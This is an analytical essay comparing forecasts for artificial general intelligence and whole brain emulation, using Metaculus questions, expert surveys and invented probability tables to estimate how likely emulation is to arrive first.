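People who work on AI or study it full-time tend to give early dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Such a program could still be bad at many other jobs. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

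Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in October Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

Some forecasts are too vague to check. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so people will be able to argue about whether Benaich was right.

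Metaculus defines its AI milestones by tests. To count as "weakly general" AI, a single system must do well on a short list of tests, including a university entrance exam and a video game. In late October 2026, the median forecast for this milestone was September 2027. For the harder milestone, the "first general AI system", the system must also pass as human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car. The median forecast for that was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. In July the medians had been August 2028 and October 2032, so in three months the first moved about one year earlier and the second about two.

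The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, surveyed in April and May 2026, expects a much longer wait. Lee reports that the institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms professionals in the top tenth of their field at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100, and the median date, assuming it does, was 2050. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 40% between 2050 and 2100, and 20% later or never, so the median without that assumption would be some years after 2050.

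The first emulation would probably fail the panel's cost test. In another Metaculus forecast, the median prediction is that one hour of the first emulation's experience will cost $7,620, or 38 times what a senior professional costs per hour. Only 41 people made this forecast, and the range was $138 to $381,000.

### Where the two sets of dates overlap

| Forecast | What has to exist | Condition | Date |
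|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its software engineers | None | Mid-2028 |
| Hassabis, Free Press Journal | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | None | 2028 or 2029 |
| General AI, Metaculus | AI that passes a set of tests, including a physical one | None | November 2030 |
| Expert panel, Lee | AI better than top professionals at most non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
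| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* | A human brain that runs for a few seconds | No AGI first, and funding stays modest | Mid-2040s at the earliest |
| Schons, Asimov Press | A generic human brain without any particular person's memories | Success with a small brain first | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Allen Institute | A human brain model that works for the same reasons a real brain does | None | A few decades away |
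| Full emulation, Metaculus | A human brain emulated in full | None | November 2073 |

The memo concludes that there is "essentially no overlap" between the dates for emulation and AGI. This is true if AGI arrives when Kokotajlo or Hassabis expects, and nearly true if it arrives when the memo forecasts, which is within 20 years and probably within five to ten. It isn't true of the expert panel's forecast, because the panel's median date for AGI is slightly later than Schons's optimistic date for emulation, and much of the panel's probability falls in the same decades as his full range.

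The panel's forecasts may deserve less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. But these were short-term forecasts, and someone who misjudges next year's test scores could still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades.

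### What AI would do to emulation's date

To find out whether emulation or AGI comes first, we need to know when emulation would arrive if nobody had yet built AGI. The memo's forecast has this condition, but the date on Metaculus also covers futures in which AI arrives first and then helps people emulate a brain.

AGI could help considerably with brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a rough schedule for a project that starts with AGI already available. Researchers would need three to twelve months to learn how neurons respond and change, because neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature. They would then need two to four months to test their methods on a mouse and another two to four to scan a person. If the steps run one after another, the total is 7 to 20 months.

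This would explain an apparent conflict between two Metaculus forecasts. If the range for emulation covers the middle half of the probability, forecasters gave a full human emulation about a 25% chance before 2042. But forecasters there gave mind uploading only a 0.5% chance of happening before AGI. Both can be right if, in nearly every case where emulation arrives before 2042, AGI comes first and leads to it.

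Still, few forecasters expect emulation to follow immediately. The combined forecast on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 1% in November 2025 and 4.5% by October 2026. Forecasters may think the work will take longer than the memo's schedule, or that nobody will bother.

### Why medians can't settle the order

Suppose AI has a 60% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2100, while emulation is certain to arrive in 2060. AI's median arrival date is 30 years earlier than emulation's, but emulation still comes first 40% of the time. If AI's later date is 2050 instead of 2100, neither median changes, but emulation never comes first.

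The chance that emulation comes first therefore depends on how likely AI is to be very late, and on how much of emulation's probability falls before then. To calculate it, divide the future into periods. If A_k and E_k are the chances that AI and emulation arrive in period k, the dates are independent, and each is equally likely to come first when both fall in the same period, then

P(emulation first) = sum over k of E_k × (chance that AI arrives after k + ½ A_k)

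Here is an invented example with four periods:

| | To 2035 | 2035 to 2050 | 2050 to 2075 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Emulation arrives | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Emulation's median is 2075, close to the date on Metaculus, and it has only a 10% chance by 2050 because Schons calls the late 2040s optimistic. The formula gives

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.225 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.1675

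or about 17%. We can also divide the same total according to when AI arrives:

| AI arrives | Chance of this | Chance that emulation is already there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 2035 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 to 2050 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 2050 to 2075 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Later | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.1125 |

Futures in which AI arrives after 2075 have only a 15% probability, but they account for two thirds of emulation's chance of coming first. A small change in the probability of very late AI therefore has a large effect on that chance. Moving 10 percentage points of AI's probability from the last period to the first lowers emulation's chance of coming first from 17% to 9%. Moving 10 points of emulation's probability from the last period to the years between 2035 and 2050 raises it only to 20%.

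The last period, after 2075, includes futures in which one or both technologies never arrive. Splitting it evenly counts emulation as first in half of the futures where both fall in that period, even if neither ever arrives. If we count emulation as first in none of those futures, its chance of coming first falls from 17% to 13%.

### The same emulation dates with other forecasts for AI

If we keep emulation's probabilities as they are and change only AI's, the answer varies enormously. The numbers below are rough guesses at what each forecast implies:

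| AI forecast | To 2035 | 2035 to 2050 | 2050 to 2075 | Later or never | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like general AI on Metaculus | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6% |
| The invented example | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 17% |
| Like the expert panel | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 37% |
| Like Hanson's median of about 2150 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 63% |

People can agree completely about neuroscience and still disagree about whether emulation is likely to arrive before engineered AI. Hanson could expect emulation to come first without being unusually optimistic about it.

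Metaculus forecasters who considered the order directly gave emulation a lower chance of coming first than any of these figures suggest. In October 2025, 434 of them gave it a 1% chance in Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital* (2016). The question's rules, set out in Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, require a "functioning, lasting, sane" emulated human before any other digital system equals people in most or all core cognitive abilities.

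The question is void if neither exists before 2060, which removes many of the futures in which emulation would have its best chance. In the invented example, suppose a question is void unless AI or emulation arrives by 2050. The chance that at least one arrives by then is 0.73, and the chance that emulation arrives by then and comes first is 0.04. Someone who thinks emulation has a 17% overall chance of coming first would be right to answer 0.04 / 0.73, or about 5%.

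The rule can't account for the whole difference, because 5% is still several times 1%. Many forecasters presumably also think AI is very unlikely to be late. The 0.5% forecast for mind uploading before AGI suggests the same, though uploading usually means copying a particular person, which is harder than Schons's generic brain.

### When the same causes move both dates

The calculations so far treat the two dates as independent, and they aren't. Better computers and a richer world would bring both closer, and a major war could delay both. Suppose that the future is equally likely to be good or bad for technology in general:

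| | To 2035 | 2035 to 2050 | 2050 to 2075 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, good conditions | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| AI, bad conditions | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Emulation, good conditions | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Emulation, bad conditions | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The averages are the same as in the original example, but emulation now comes first 4% of the time in good conditions and 20.5% of the time in bad ones, which averages to about 12% instead of 17%. The chance is lower because emulation can come first only if AI is late, and in this example emulation is usually late when AI is.

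Other causes would push the dates for AI and emulation in opposite directions. Governments might ban work on advanced AI but allow emulation, or investors might lose faith in AI, freeing researchers and processors for other projects. We can represent this by pairing conditions that are bad for AI with conditions that are good for emulation, and vice versa. Emulation then comes first 42% of the time when conditions are bad for AI and 0.5% of the time when they are good, or about 21% overall.

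The chance that emulation comes first depends on why AI is late, if it is. If progress is slow everywhere, emulation gains little from the extra time. A long ban on AI would help emulation much more, but the memo's author doubts that there will be a global moratorium that lasts until emulation is ready.

### Koene's case for a hedge

Randal Koene's *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (June 2024) describes another way that AI might be late. It starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that people should be uncertain about how much more "effective compute" AGI needs, not directly about how many years it will take. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected it to grow about ten-billion-fold in the 2020s, or ten tenfold steps. Improvements in ordinary chips, even at their fastest, had provided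 only 1 to 1.5 such steps per decade.

Much of that growth can't be repeated. A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending $100 billion, but the world economy isn't big enough for another 100,000-fold increase. Chip makers can specialise their chips for AI only once. Aschenbrenner therefore expected AGI either within about a decade or after "a long, slow slog".

The chance of AGI arriving in a given decade could fall sharply once growth slows. Suppose AGI needs up to 16 more tenfold steps of growth, with every amount in that range equally likely. If the first decade provides ten steps, the chance that AGI arrives in that decade is 10/16, or about 63%. If growth then slows to 1.5 steps per decade, the next decade adds only about 9 percentage points, and the six steps left after the first decade take 40 years.

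Koene thought the slow case deserved as much attention as the fast one. He argued that if the largest affordable computers fail to produce AGI, building larger ones will probably cost more than hiring people to do the same research. Developers would then need new ideas, some of which might have to come from the human brain. He concluded that anyone who wants to hedge for the next decade should work on whole brain emulation now.

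He wanted to study whole brains because he thought intelligence might depend on how several algorithms work together. The visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the networks that store a memory after one experience each do something different, and researchers who study only one would miss how they interact. He also wanted models based on detailed scans of particular brains, so that researchers could follow a single thought through its circuits from beginning to end, which they can't do with recordings that show only which activity tends to occur together.

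In the invented example, emulation comes first only if AI hasn't arrived by 2035. If 2035 passes without AI, emulation's chance of coming first therefore doubles, from 17% to about 34%.

But Koene's argument is a better case for brain-inspired AI arriving first than for emulation doing so. He expects developers to turn to the brain for algorithms, and by the spillover argument they could use what they found in engineered AI before anyone finished an emulation. They could also test new ideas quickly with the data centres, engineers and trained models left over from the boom, while emulation researchers would still have to scan a brain.

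Anyone who accepts Koene's premise should therefore shift some of AI's probability from the distant future to earlier years. In the example, if AI has not arrived by 2035, it has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2075, and a 30% chance of arriving later. If insights from the brain move half of that last 30% to before 2075, emulation's chance of coming first falls from 34% to 27%. That is still more than the original 17%, so a stall in AI would help emulation even if the brain research succeeded, but by less than the 34% figure suggests.

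Koene wrote that people would know within a few years whether the rapid growth had failed to produce AGI. Aschenbrenner expected the growth to last until the early 2030s, so by late 2026 it was too early to tell whether it had failed. Meanwhile, forecasts on Metaculus had moved to earlier dates for AI.
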